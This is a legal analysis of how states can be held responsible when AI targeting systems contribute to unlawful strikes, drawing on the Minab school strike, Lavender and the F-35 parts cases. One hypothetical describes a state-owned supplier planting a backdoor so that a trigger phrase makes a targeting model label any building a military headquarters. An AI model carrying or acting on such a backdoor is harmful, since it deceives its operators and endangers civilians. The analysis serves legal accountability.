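A cloud company's influence over an attack is usually more remote than a model developer's. Suppose a data centre operator in State C restarts its servers during a campaign, State A's no-strike list does not reload, and the system then nominates a hospital as a target. The restart is not an act of either state, because it was routine maintenance by a commercial company and neither state had ordered it. The attack is still an act of State A, because A's officers carried it out without the list.

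The result could be different if A's cyber command took over running the data centre and told the company's technicians which machines to restart, because the technicians would then be acting on A's instructions. Article 5 might also apply to some of a cloud company's work. Chen and colleagues mention internet providers that the law requires to carry out surveillance, and a cloud company that had to intercept communications for A's target lists would be in a similar position. It would be exercising governmental authority when it intercepted communications, but not when it did other work such as cooling the building.

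On attribution, C has a strong case that it did nothing. A company's conduct does not become C's because it happens on C's territory, or because C licensed the data centre and taxes it. C may still have had a duty to prevent harm, but if it breached that duty, it would be responsible for its own omission rather than for the company's conduct.

### A backdoor from a state-owned supplier

The case against a foreign state looks strongest when that state owns the supplier. Suppose B owns the company that made A's model, and the company has hidden a backdoor that makes the model label any building as a military headquarters when a certain phrase appears in the input. Somebody uses the phrase, and A bombs a school in E.

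State ownership is not enough to make the backdoor B's act. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 treats a company as separate by default from the state that owns it, but notes that tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state when the state used its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result. E would therefore look for a message from a ministry, a decision by government-appointed directors, or a payment from an intelligence service for the backdoor.

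Chen and colleagues illustrate effective control with a similar example, in which a state secretly contracts a software company to embed malicious code in a program that other states use, oversees the production and makes sure that the program reaches its targets. If B did the same, inserting the backdoor was B's act, regardless of B's shareholding in the company.

The backdoor would be harder to attribute to B if the company's managers had added it on their own initiative to please the government, or if a single engineer had sold access to criminals. Some states legally require companies to help their intelligence services, as China does in its National Intelligence Law of 2017. Such a law makes a secret order more plausible, but a general duty to cooperate does not prove that anyone gave one in this case.

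If B's own intelligence officers sent the phrase, E would not need to attribute the company's conduct to B, because the officers are a state organ. The bombing would remain A's act, since A's air force carried it out. But A would have a much better argument that it broke no rule, because B's intelligence service had deliberately deceived A's officers.

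## When an AI error is a breach and when it is an accident

An attack by State A's air force is State A's act, but it may break no rule, even if the software was wrong and nobody deceived the officers. The main obligations on attacks depend on what the attackers knew and could have found out, so the same software error can lead to a breach in one attack and an accident in another.

A may also have breached an obligation months before the attack, when it bought the system or put it into use. A's contracts and tests matter much more to such a claim than what the officers believed on the day of the attack.

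### What an attacker must do to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the one that puts civilians in less danger.

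How much checking is feasible depends mostly on the time and sensors available. A crew under rocket fire may have seconds and one blurred image. Staff choosing fixed buildings to attack next week can order new satellite images and ask somebody who knows the town. If the army could have waited an hour, an hour's checking was feasible, even if the software had already nominated another target. The check also needs a source other than the one behind the nomination, because rereading an old database entry doesn't show whether it is correct.

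If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building, such as a home or school, is making an effective contribution to military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023. Neither text specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, which is a problem when software expresses doubt as a number. An officer who sees a score of 0.92 for a school knows that some doubt remains, but not whether it is enough for the presumption to apply. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the equivalent presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

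Lack of intent is a weak defence for an attacker who skipped a feasible check. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, though the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. Pacholska cites the US military's investigation to show that lawyers commonly treat such an attack as a violation of the rules on both precautions and distinction.

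### Honest and reasonable mistakes of fact

The case is harder if the officers took every feasible precaution and were still wrong. They did not breach the duty to take precautions, so E's claim depends on whether the attack breached the principle of distinction.

Some lawyers think a mistaken attack on civilians breaches Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol prohibits attacks on civilians without mentioning intent, but its list of grave breaches, which states must prosecute as crimes, covers only attacks made "wilfully". On this reading, the drafters required intent for the crime but not for the basic rule, so a mistaken attack breaches the rule even if nobody committed a crime. This fits Gaeta's position that mistakes make no difference under many of the rules on attacks.

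Marko Milanovic considered the question in 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, mistaking it for a hostile missile. The Articles contain no general excuse for mistakes of fact, so he looked for the answer in the particular rule that the state is accused of breaking. Under the rule of distinction, he suggested, directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate. On this view, an officer who has good grounds to believe that a building is a barracks has directed the attack at a barracks even if the belief is wrong, but an officer who has no good reason for the belief can't use this argument.

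Pacholska reaches a similar conclusion from what courts and states have said. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on violations in the war between the two countries, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible, because the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the English High Court described the rule of distinction as prohibiting intentional attacks on civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent.

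Pacholska also argues from the Rendulic rule, under which a court judges commanders by the information they had at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his belief was honest. Pacholska is unsure whether a rule from criminal trials applies to states.

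States often compensate the victims of mistaken attacks without admitting responsibility, but they do the same after obvious violations. She therefore rejects a popular argument for her own position, in which some lawyers infer from these payments that such mistakes are lawful.

Pacholska calls her conclusion "defensible", but the support for it is weak. The English court was deciding whether Britain could lawfully sell arms to Saudi Arabia, not whether Saudi Arabia owed anybody reparation. The Claims Commission also named indiscriminate attacks as unlawful, so a lack of intent to hit civilians would not by itself have cleared Eritrea.

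Under human rights law, a state can be at fault even when the people who fired were not. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, honestly believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) that the soldiers' actions did not violate the right to life. It found that the United Kingdom had still violated that right, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly and had given the soldiers false information as if it were certain. An officer whose software presents a doubtful target as confirmed is in much the same position as those soldiers.

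An honest mistake is harder to claim when the error rate is known. In the earlier example, A's officers catch 15 of the 20 errors in an average 1,000 nominations and approve the other five. An officer can reasonably believe that any one of the approved targets is lawful. But if the system makes 1,000 nominations in a day and the errors are independent, the chance that A approves at least one wrong target is more than 99%, and A's commander knows this. The arguments of Milanovic and Pacholska cover the officer's belief about a particular building, but they don't obviously cover the commander's decision to run the process.

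A known error rate cannot be unlawful in itself, because human intelligence staff make errors too and no army could fight without accepting some. The commander's decision is better judged under the duty to take precautions, by asking what A could feasibly have done to reduce the error rate.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that if approving targets at high speed becomes normal, people may start to judge a commander's care against that practice. More harm would then count as a reasonable mistake, even though the law had not changed.

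### Malfunctions and force majeure

State A could argue instead that its officers made no mistake and the system malfunctioned. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a weapon's simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an excuse under Article 23 of the Articles. She distinguishes this from a design flaw, which a state may be responsible for overlooking, and warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error.

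To invoke force majeure, a state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. In the International Law Commission's standard example, a storm or damage to an aircraft forces the pilot into another state's airspace. The excuse fails if the state's conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk of it arising.

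A wrong nomination meets almost none of these conditions. According to the Commission, an event is unforeseen only if the state neither foresaw it nor could easily have done so, but A measured the system's 2% error rate before fielding it. The error also didn't make it impossible for A to obey the law, since an officer could have rejected the nomination or waited for another image. A arguably also accepted the risk by choosing to use a system it knew would sometimes be wrong.

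The excuse applies more easily to a bomb that breaks in flight. If State A aims a bomb at a barracks and a sound guidance fin snaps on the way, nobody can stop the bomb from falling on a house. But State A would lose the excuse if it had skipped the fin's maintenance.

A would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the secret update, because a buyer can easily foresee that a supplier with the power to change its software will use that power. The update also did not force anyone to attack. A would do better to argue that its officers made an honest and reasonable mistake.

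### Duties to review and test a system before use

A state can breach an obligation before any attack takes place, because responsibility does not require damage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It does not specify how to carry out this weapons review or require the state to publish the result. The United States is not bound by the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

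Boutin argues that software which only recommends targets can still be a "means or method of warfare", even if states claim it is not a weapon. Her reading makes sense for a system like State A's, whose output largely determines which buildings the air force attacks, but it is less convincing for a program that only translates documents.

All four Geneva Conventions also begin with a promise to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances". The United States has ratified them and is bound by this promise. Part of the promise concerns a state's own forces, and the usual example is the duty to train soldiers in the law. Boutin argues that it also applies to software, so a state must design and train its systems to meet IHL standards and must not adopt one that cannot comply.

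Boutin argues that a state that buys its AI must diligently seek information from the supplier and test the product. Technical complexity, commercial secrecy and what she calls "wilful blindness" are not excuses. If A never asked whether the company could change the model remotely, it could not rely on its ignorance. However, she draws these duties from general rules, which don't specify how many tests are enough.

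#### Systems with several suppliers

A review that only collects a certificate for each component can miss errors in the combined system. Suppose a company's vision model labels 99% of buildings correctly and an ally's database has the right use for 99% of them. If the errors are independent and a nomination is sound only when both are right, about 2% of nominations will be unsound, even though each supplier can truthfully report a 1% error rate. The reviewers therefore need to test the whole system with the officers from A who will use it, at the pace they will work.

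They also need to test it in the conditions they expect to fight in. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times cites these figures to explain why Ukrainian drone companies distrust automatic targeting. The figures show that a test in clear weather is a poor guide to performance in fog, but they are old and measure object recognition, so they don't show what share of Maven's nominations is wrong now.

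#### Model updates

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. Applied literally to software, this could mean a new legal review every week. A more workable rule would require a new review only for updates that can change what the system nominates, such as a new model or a lower threshold, and not for a new menu colour.

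Even an AI model's developers often cannot predict how a given change will alter its behaviour. A could therefore rerun the same set of tests after every update and have its lawyers review the system again if the results moved beyond a fixed limit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires this kind of retesting after software changes, but it covers weapon systems and may not apply to software that only recommends targets. Maven's users can also choose among models from several companies, so approval of one combination does not cover the others.

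#### Suppliers' test results

A state may use a supplier's results as evidence, but it must still reach its own conclusion. Under the Red Cross guide, a buyer must likewise do its own review even if the seller has already done one. State A would need to know what the company tested the model on and which errors it counted, and then repeat enough of the tests to check the results. A small state may not have the staff to do this for every component, but it could share the work with allies who buy the same system.

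### SIPRI's study of how states buy military AI

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) examines how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom are trying to buy military AI faster. The SIPRI study, published in February, draws on public documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop.

Armed forces built their purchasing systems for large machines. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. Software changes too quickly for such a long process, and governments feel pressure from rivals and recent wars. In January 2026 the head of the Pentagon told his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin found that states are working more closely with suppliers, buying in small, repeated steps, and trying different ways to make sure that a product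 is lawful, safe and reliable.

They found it difficult to establish how these states carry out their commitments on responsible AI within the faster processes. This finding covers only what outsiders can see, and a ministry may test thoroughly in secret. In their view, a state's legal obligations and policy commitments require its buyers to question whether they need an AI system at all, keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision.

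Goussac and Boulanin think speed and legality can be compatible. Buying in small steps gives a ministry more chances to stop and test, if it uses them. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods, and that they discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. They also want states to settle legal requirements before inviting bids and to write those requirements into contracts. If A had done so, its contract could have required the company to announce every update.

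### What State A had to know and do

Suppose A's system makes 1,000 nominations a day, and that officers who check them properly catch three-quarters of the errors.

| | Error rate of 2% | Error rate of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified targets a day | 20 | 90 |
| Errors the officers catch | 15 | 67 or 68 |
| Wrong targets they approve | 5 | 22 or 23 |
| Wrong targets approved if nobody checks | 20 | 90 |

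A did not know that the error rate had risen to 9% after the update, but its officers' own work would soon have shown it. They were used to rejecting about 15 nominations a day and would now be rejecting more than 60. A could also have compared a random sample of 100 nominations a day with fresh evidence. This check would have taken so little work that it is hard to call it unfeasible. If A had investigated whenever the sample contained six or more errors, it would have had about a 90% chance of noticing the change on the first day, with a false alarm only about once every two months.

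The timing of the strike therefore matters. If it came an hour after the update, A's officers had good grounds to trust the system, and A has a real defence under Milanovic's and Pacholska's reading of distinction. If it came two weeks later, A should have known. In either case, E could bring a separate claim that A failed in its duties by fielding software that a supplier could change without notice, but E would have to show that this failure led to the strike.

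A needed to know when someone had last confirmed how the building was used. If D's record was dated six years earlier, A should have looked for a newer image before attacking a fixed target. If the record had no date, A should have asked for one. A's mistake would be reasonable if D had marked the old location as recently confirmed and a new image showed nothing unusual.

**The unchecked approval.** A knew that about 20 nominations a day would be wrong, and the officers' checks were the safeguard against them. When the officers stopped checking, A had no reasonable basis for trusting any single nomination on the system's output alone, so this is the clearest breach of the three. The 2% error rate may be lower than that of human analysts, but that makes no difference. If A gave five officers 1,000 nominations to clear in a ten-hour shift, each officer had three minutes per nomination, and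 the commander would have to explain why A could not have used more officers or attacked fewer targets.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm, puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children, and has identified 157 of the victims by name. The county prosecutor counted 156 dead. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon citing a reported figure of at least 175, which they said would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

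The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base next door. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, about ten years or more before the strike. Airwars cites Reuters findings that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and that playground markings were visible from space.

#### Reported causes

Most of the explanations come from anonymous officials, who told American newspapers that officers at Central Command had produced the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. An official says in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it. Wes Bryant,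 a former Pentagon official, told the AP that staff cuts under Pete Hegseth had stopped an office's work on updating the no-strike lists.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarises a more damaging account that three sources gave CNN. They said the software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

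#### The role of AI

Maven helped to identify targets and choose weapons in the campaign, according to senior officials cited by the Arms Control Association. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether an AI model caused the error at Minab. Like Joshi, the newspaper reported that Claude did not create targets directly, but it said Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the error.

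Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argue that it helped turn old data into attacks faster than people could check the data. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 70 seconds, and report that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of them. Speed explains Minab less well than it explains later strikes. The missiles arrived less than two hours after the first explosions in Tehran, so planners had probably prepared the attack before the war, when they had more time. In discussing why analysts' doubts about the school did not reach commanders, Woodcock and Dorsey argue that systems such as Maven, Claude and Grok make poor communication within the military worse, but they do not say that Claude or Grok picked the school as a target.

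Software might even have prevented the strike. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person.

#### Official findings

An initial inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but he did not accept responsibility and said a fuller investigation was nearly finished. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." By mid-October the Pentagon had published no findings. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School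 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report, which had been nearly finished for months, would be released after the 3 November elections at the earliest. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

#### Whether the strike was a breach

If the reporting is accurate, there is a strong case that the attackers breached their duty to take precautions. The school was a fixed building, the United States chose when to start the war, and a recent satellite image would have raised doubts at once. The attackers would then have had to presume that the building was civilian.

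The best defence is that nobody who planned the attack knew about the school. Article 57 addresses the people who plan and decide, so the analyst's knowledge does not automatically count as theirs, even though they all worked for the same state. But a mistake has to be reasonable as well as honest, and planners who ignored alerts about old data could hardly call theirs reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey think that commanders should have known of the risk and that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably reckless. They draw partly on a former intelligence analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years, and that managers accepted long delays. If he is right, the United States had failed to maintain its data long before the attack.

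The Minab strike resembles the version of the State A example with old data, except that the United States reportedly got the data from its own intelligence service, so it has no ally or supplier to blame for them. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) groups the strike with those in Kunduz and Kabul as preventable tragedies, neither of which involved a language model.

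### Lavender and the checking of targets in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's Lavender system describes a failure closer to the unchecked approval. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

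The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's directives.

The same software leads to different legal results under the two accounts. If an analyst checks the original intelligence and finds good evidence that a man is a fighter, a mistake may be honest and reasonable. An analyst who spends twenty seconds confirming only that the target is a man has not verified that he is a fighter, and an army that knows one name in ten on the list is wrong cannot reasonably treat the list as proof.

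## When a foreign state aids or assists by supplying a component

If the secret update was not an act of State B, State E can still argue that B helped State A to break the law. It can argue the same about State C, where the servers run, and State D, whose intelligence service sent the location data. Under Article 16 of the Articles, a state is responsible if it aids or assists another state's wrongful act. The helper is responsible only for its help, not for the strike itself, which may reduce what it has to pay. James Crawford, who led the last years of drafting, at first regarded the article as partly new law, but the International Court of Justice recognised it as customary law in *Bosnia v. Serbia*.

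### The elements of Article 16

E would have to prove that a state gave help, that A committed a wrongful act, and that the help contributed significantly to that act. E would also have to prove that the assisting state knew the circumstances, and that the act would have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

Help can take almost any form. Harriet Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, mentions weapons, export credit guarantees, airbases, satellite phones and intelligence for finding targets. An AI model, server time or a stream of location data would also count. Praising a military campaign does not. On the traditional view, a failure to act does not count either, though some scholars dispute that view.

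The act that the state helped with must be unlawful. Suppose A's officers made an honest and reasonable mistake, and a court accepts that such a mistake does not breach the principle of distinction. If A broke no other rule, there is no wrongful act that B, C or D could have assisted, so A's defence also protects them from claims under Article 16.

How large the contribution must be is less settled. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that help need not be essential to the act if it "contributed significantly" to it. A later passage mentions help that contributed "only to a minor degree". An analysis on the American law site Just Security concludes that a significant contribution is enough, but that a modest one could be too. Moynihan thinks the contribution must be significant. She has the better argument, because the later passage is about how much a helping state must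 pay, not whether it is responsible.

Two of Moynihan's examples show roughly what counts as a significant contribution. A state that lets foreign aircraft refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack contributes significantly, because the attack would be much harder without the base. A state that gives ten jeeps to another country's traffic police probably does not, even if this frees the country's other jeeps for abuses elsewhere. If A attacks a building that a supplied model nominated, the model is like the base. Free computing for A's army payroll is more like the jeeps, even if A then uses its own servers for targeting.

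One of Maven's data sources might contribute nothing to most strikes but be decisive in one, so a court would need to examine the particular strike rather than the source's share of the system's data. B does not have a complete defence just because A could have bought a similar model elsewhere, since the help need not be essential.

A state that helps is responsible only if the act would also be wrongful had it acted itself, so it is not held to rules it never accepted. This requirement rarely matters for attacks on civilians, because the main rules are customary and bind every state, but it could matter for treaty duties. If a NATO ally put Maven into service without the weapons review that Additional Protocol I requires, the United States could answer that it is not a party to the Protocol. E would then have to show that the duty to review weapons is also customary.

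### Knowledge and intent

Article 16 requires the assisting state to act "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and does not mention intent. But the International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that a state is responsible only if the relevant organ "intended, by the aid or assistance given, to facilitate" the wrongful conduct.

This difference could decide most claims against supplier states. B may license an export to support its industry or please an ally, without wanting A to hit civilians. If intent means purpose, B is not responsible even if it knows exactly what A will do with the model.

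Lawyers who reject an intent requirement rely on the text of the article and argue that the requirement would make the rule almost useless, since governments rarely say they want to help with a violation. Those who accept it point out that most governments favoured it during the drafting. The United States asked the Commission to make the requirement explicit and to interpret it narrowly. Supporters also worry that a rule based on knowledge alone would discourage states from cooperating.

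Moynihan concludes that Article 16 requires both knowledge and intent, but her definition of intent removes most of the disagreement. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a consequence if they know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". By analogy, a state intends to facilitate a violation, whatever its motive, if it knows or is virtually certain that the recipient will use its help unlawfully. B could not deny intent by saying that it only wanted the export revenue. Her solution is sensible, though it borrows from criminal law because courts have rarely interpreted Article 16.

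According to Moynihan, most commentators also require the assisting state to know of the specific illegality, so it isn't enough for B to know that A is at war and uses its model. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court did not find Serbia complicit in genocide, because the evidence did not establish that Serbia knew of the killers' specific intent when it supplied its help.

A state can therefore know a system's error rate without knowing of a violation. In the earlier example, A approves about five wrong targets a day even when its officers check properly. B can be almost certain that this will happen again today, but each approval may be an honest and reasonable mistake. If B learns that the officers have stopped checking, it can be almost certain that A will break the law, because A no longer has a reasonable basis for trusting the nominations. B still cannot say which buildings A will hit.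 A court might require knowledge of a particular attack, but this would excuse a helper that expected many violations merely because it could not identify the targets in advance.

Article 41 sets a stricter rule for serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that states may never depart from, such as the ban on torture. A state must not help to maintain a situation created by such a breach, and a claimant need not prove knowledge or intent. The rule is of little use to the families in E, because a single air strike may leave no continuing situation for another state to maintain.

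### Wilful blindness

A government that suspects its help is contributing to violations may prefer not to find out. Moynihan calls this wilful blindness if the government deliberately avoids knowing, despite credible evidence that the recipient is breaking the law or will do so, and she thinks it satisfies the knowledge requirement. English and American criminal law similarly treat defendants as having known the truth if they suspected it and avoided confirming it so that they could later deny knowledge.

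Carelessness alone does not make B responsible under Article 16. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed making a state responsible if it "knows or should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. Article 16 therefore does not oblige B to investigate how A uses the model. But if B has credible evidence of violations and refuses to examine it, a court may infer that it knew.

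Moynihan thinks a state cannot ignore readily available evidence from court judgments, fact-finding commissions or independent monitors on the ground. She is more cautious about other public information, which may be disputed or may not have reached the government. A viral video of a destroyed clinic would show B that something had gone wrong, but not whether A had checked the target.

It also matters who in the government knows. Suppose B's embassy in A learns that A's officers approve targets within seconds, but the ministry that licenses the model never hears of it. Moynihan would treat B as knowing, because diplomats' acts are attributable to the state. The Commission's commentary refers more narrowly to the awareness of the organ "providing aid or assistance", so B could argue that only the ministry's knowledge counts.

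The company's engineers are the most likely to notice a bad update, since they may see error reports before anyone else. Their knowledge does not count as B's unless they tell an official or their conduct is attributable to B under another rule. B could therefore lack the knowledge needed for responsibility even when the company has it.

### A company's sale and a state's help

E's main obstacle is that Article 16 applies only to help from a state. The article does not mention entities within a state's jurisdiction, although the researcher Yashweer Singh, in an opinion piece for The Wire, describes it as covering a "state or entity within its jurisdiction". He also suggests that suppliers of AI models could meet the test of significant contribution sooner than they admit, and he may be right about that. But if a company in B sells A a model, the sale is the company's help, and Article 16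 applies to B only if B itself did something to help.

| How the component reaches A | What the supplier state does | Is it help by a state? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells it and needs no licence | Nothing | No |
| A company exports it under a licence | An official permits the export | Arguably |
| One government sells it to another | The state supplies the component | Yes |
| A state-owned company sells it | It depends on who decided on the sale | Only if the sale is attributable to the state, for example because a ministry ordered it |
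| An intelligence service shares it | The state supplies the data | Yes |

Export licences are the most difficult case. If B's law prohibits the export without a licence, an official who grants one makes the supply possible, which looks like help. B could reply that the official only lifted B's own restriction, and that if this counted as help, a state with no export controls would be less exposed to responsibility than one that checks what its companies sell. That reply is reasonable for a routine licence, but much less convincing if the official knew that A was using earlier versions of the model in unlawful attacks.

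In a government-to-government sale, the company may do all the technical work, but the state delivers the product. The United States government sells many weapons this way, buying them from the manufacturer and reselling them to the foreign buyer. A single system can also include help from both a state and a company. If an ally bought Maven from Palantir, the sale would not in itself be help from the United States, but any vision models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied with it would be.

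Sharing intelligence is the clearest form of state help, but it can be hard to prove what the sender knew. Moynihan gives the example of a state that contributes to a long-term picture of a terrorist group and may not know how the recipient will use each piece of intelligence. An intelligence service that sends coordinates to a targeting cell during a bombing campaign knows much more about how they will be used.

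The assisting state must have the knowledge when it gives the help. If B's government sold A a model that A runs on its own computers, and learned of the violations a month later, the delivery was not knowing assistance. If the model needs weekly updates or a daily connection to a government server, B gives new help with each update or connection, including after it learns of the violations. Article 16 therefore places a greater continuing burden on a state that provides a service than on one that delivers a finished product.

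### Help to armed groups

Article 16 covers only help to "another State". If B gave its targeting software to a rebel militia, B would not be responsible under the article for assisting the militia's attacks, unless the militia's conduct was attributable to another state.

Some lawyers would extend the rule by analogy to aid given to armed groups. Austria did so in 2013, when it warned that suppliers of arms to the Syrian opposition could be responsible for assisting the opposition's violations. Just Security's analysis points out that the drafters doubted whether armed groups had obligations of their own under international law, whereas lawyers now widely accept that they do. It also relies on *Bosnia v. Serbia*, in which the International Court of Justice used Article 16 as a guide when it considered Serbia's help to the Bosnian Serb army. But the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention's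 ban on complicity, so its judgment only indirectly supports a general rule.

B could still break other rules by arming the militia, as the United States did by arming the contras.

### The Dutch case on F-35 parts

Lawsuits over F-35 fighter jet parts are the closest comparison for AI components, because parts from many countries enter a shared supply and a customer may use them in unlawful attacks.

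The Netherlands hosts a regional hub for the F-35. According to Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, the United States supplies the parts stored there, and Israel is among the countries that receive them. A 2016 general licence with no end date allowed deliveries without a separate decision on each one. After the war in Gaza began, the minister reviewed the licence and let the exports continue.

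Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. They lost in December 2023, but in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to stop the exports because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of IHL. On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) set that order aside because it thought the Court of Appeal should have left the assessment of that risk to the minister. It held that the minister did not have to reassess a licence when circumstances changed but, having chosen to do so, had to apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if there was such a risk. The court gave the minister six weeks to repeat the assessment.

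After the reassessment, the government kept the ban on exports to Israel, as the organisations had wanted, according to PAX's *Crucial victory*. The ban covers direct exports, the last of which PAX dates to February 2024. The government's lawyers had argued that a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts itself, according to WorldECR (2025). That argument would not by itself defeat a claim under Article 16, since help need not be essential, but it could reduce the compensation.

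The ruling did not depend on Article 16. A Dutch decree implements the arms-trade rules that bind the Netherlands, and the judges held that people at risk from the weapons could rely on it, which allowed the organisations to sue on behalf of civilians in Gaza. "Clear risk" is also a lower standard than the near-certainty Moynihan requires. The ban therefore does not show that the Netherlands would have been responsible for assisting Israel if deliveries had continued.

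If B had the same rules, they would apply to A's model only if B's law classed it as military equipment. If B had granted an open-ended licence covering every later version, the minister could refuse to reopen it after reports of bad strikes, which is a serious weakness when the product changes every few weeks. The procurator general, who advises the Supreme Court, had thought that the minister must reassess a licence when new information revealed a clear risk. This kind of lawsuit would probably not affect C's servers or D's data feed, because an ordinary cloud service may need no licence and intelligence services share data outside the licensing system.

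### The British case on F-35 parts

The United Kingdom is one of the F-35 programme's eight partner nations and makes more of the aircraft's components, including ejection seats and tail sections, than any country except the United States. Israel is only a customer, but every new F-35 it buys contains British parts, and it draws spares from a global pool that British companies help supply.

In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL in Gaza and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it exempted F-35 components unless it could identify them as going to Israel. The defence secretary had advised that cutting off Israel would disrupt the whole F-35 programme, which would damage NATO's defences and American confidence in Britain.

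Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, relying partly on Article 16. It accepted that this argument would require the court to decide whether Israel's conduct in Gaza was lawful. In June 2025 the High Court refused to let the claim proceed. Males and Steyn (2025) explained in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* that English courts generally cannot apply a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and that decisions on defence and foreign relations belong to ministers. The government's export guidance referred to international obligations, but the judges found that the minister had deliberately acted outside it.

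They treated customary law, including the rule behind Article 16, similarly. They were willing to assume the obligations existed, but not to let them restrict ministers on national defence. If they had been able to rule on the treaties, they would have asked only whether the government's view of its obligations was tenable, and they thought it was.

On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, which ended the case in the British courts. In *Al-Haq v SSBT*, Lord Justice Dingemans (2025) relied mainly on the finding that the minister had not applied the guidance. Al-Haq pointed out that the courts had found only that they could not decide whether the exports were compatible with international law. The people the claim was meant to protect were left without a court willing to answer that question. Nicaragua has taken a related dispute, over Germany's support for Israel,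 to the International Court of Justice.

The High Court also held that the exemption did not create the "grave risk to life" in Gaza and that suspending the parts would not remove it. A supplier state might cite this finding to show that its contribution was small. But the judges were discussing whether the licences could facilitate crimes under British law, and did not apply the test of significant contribution.

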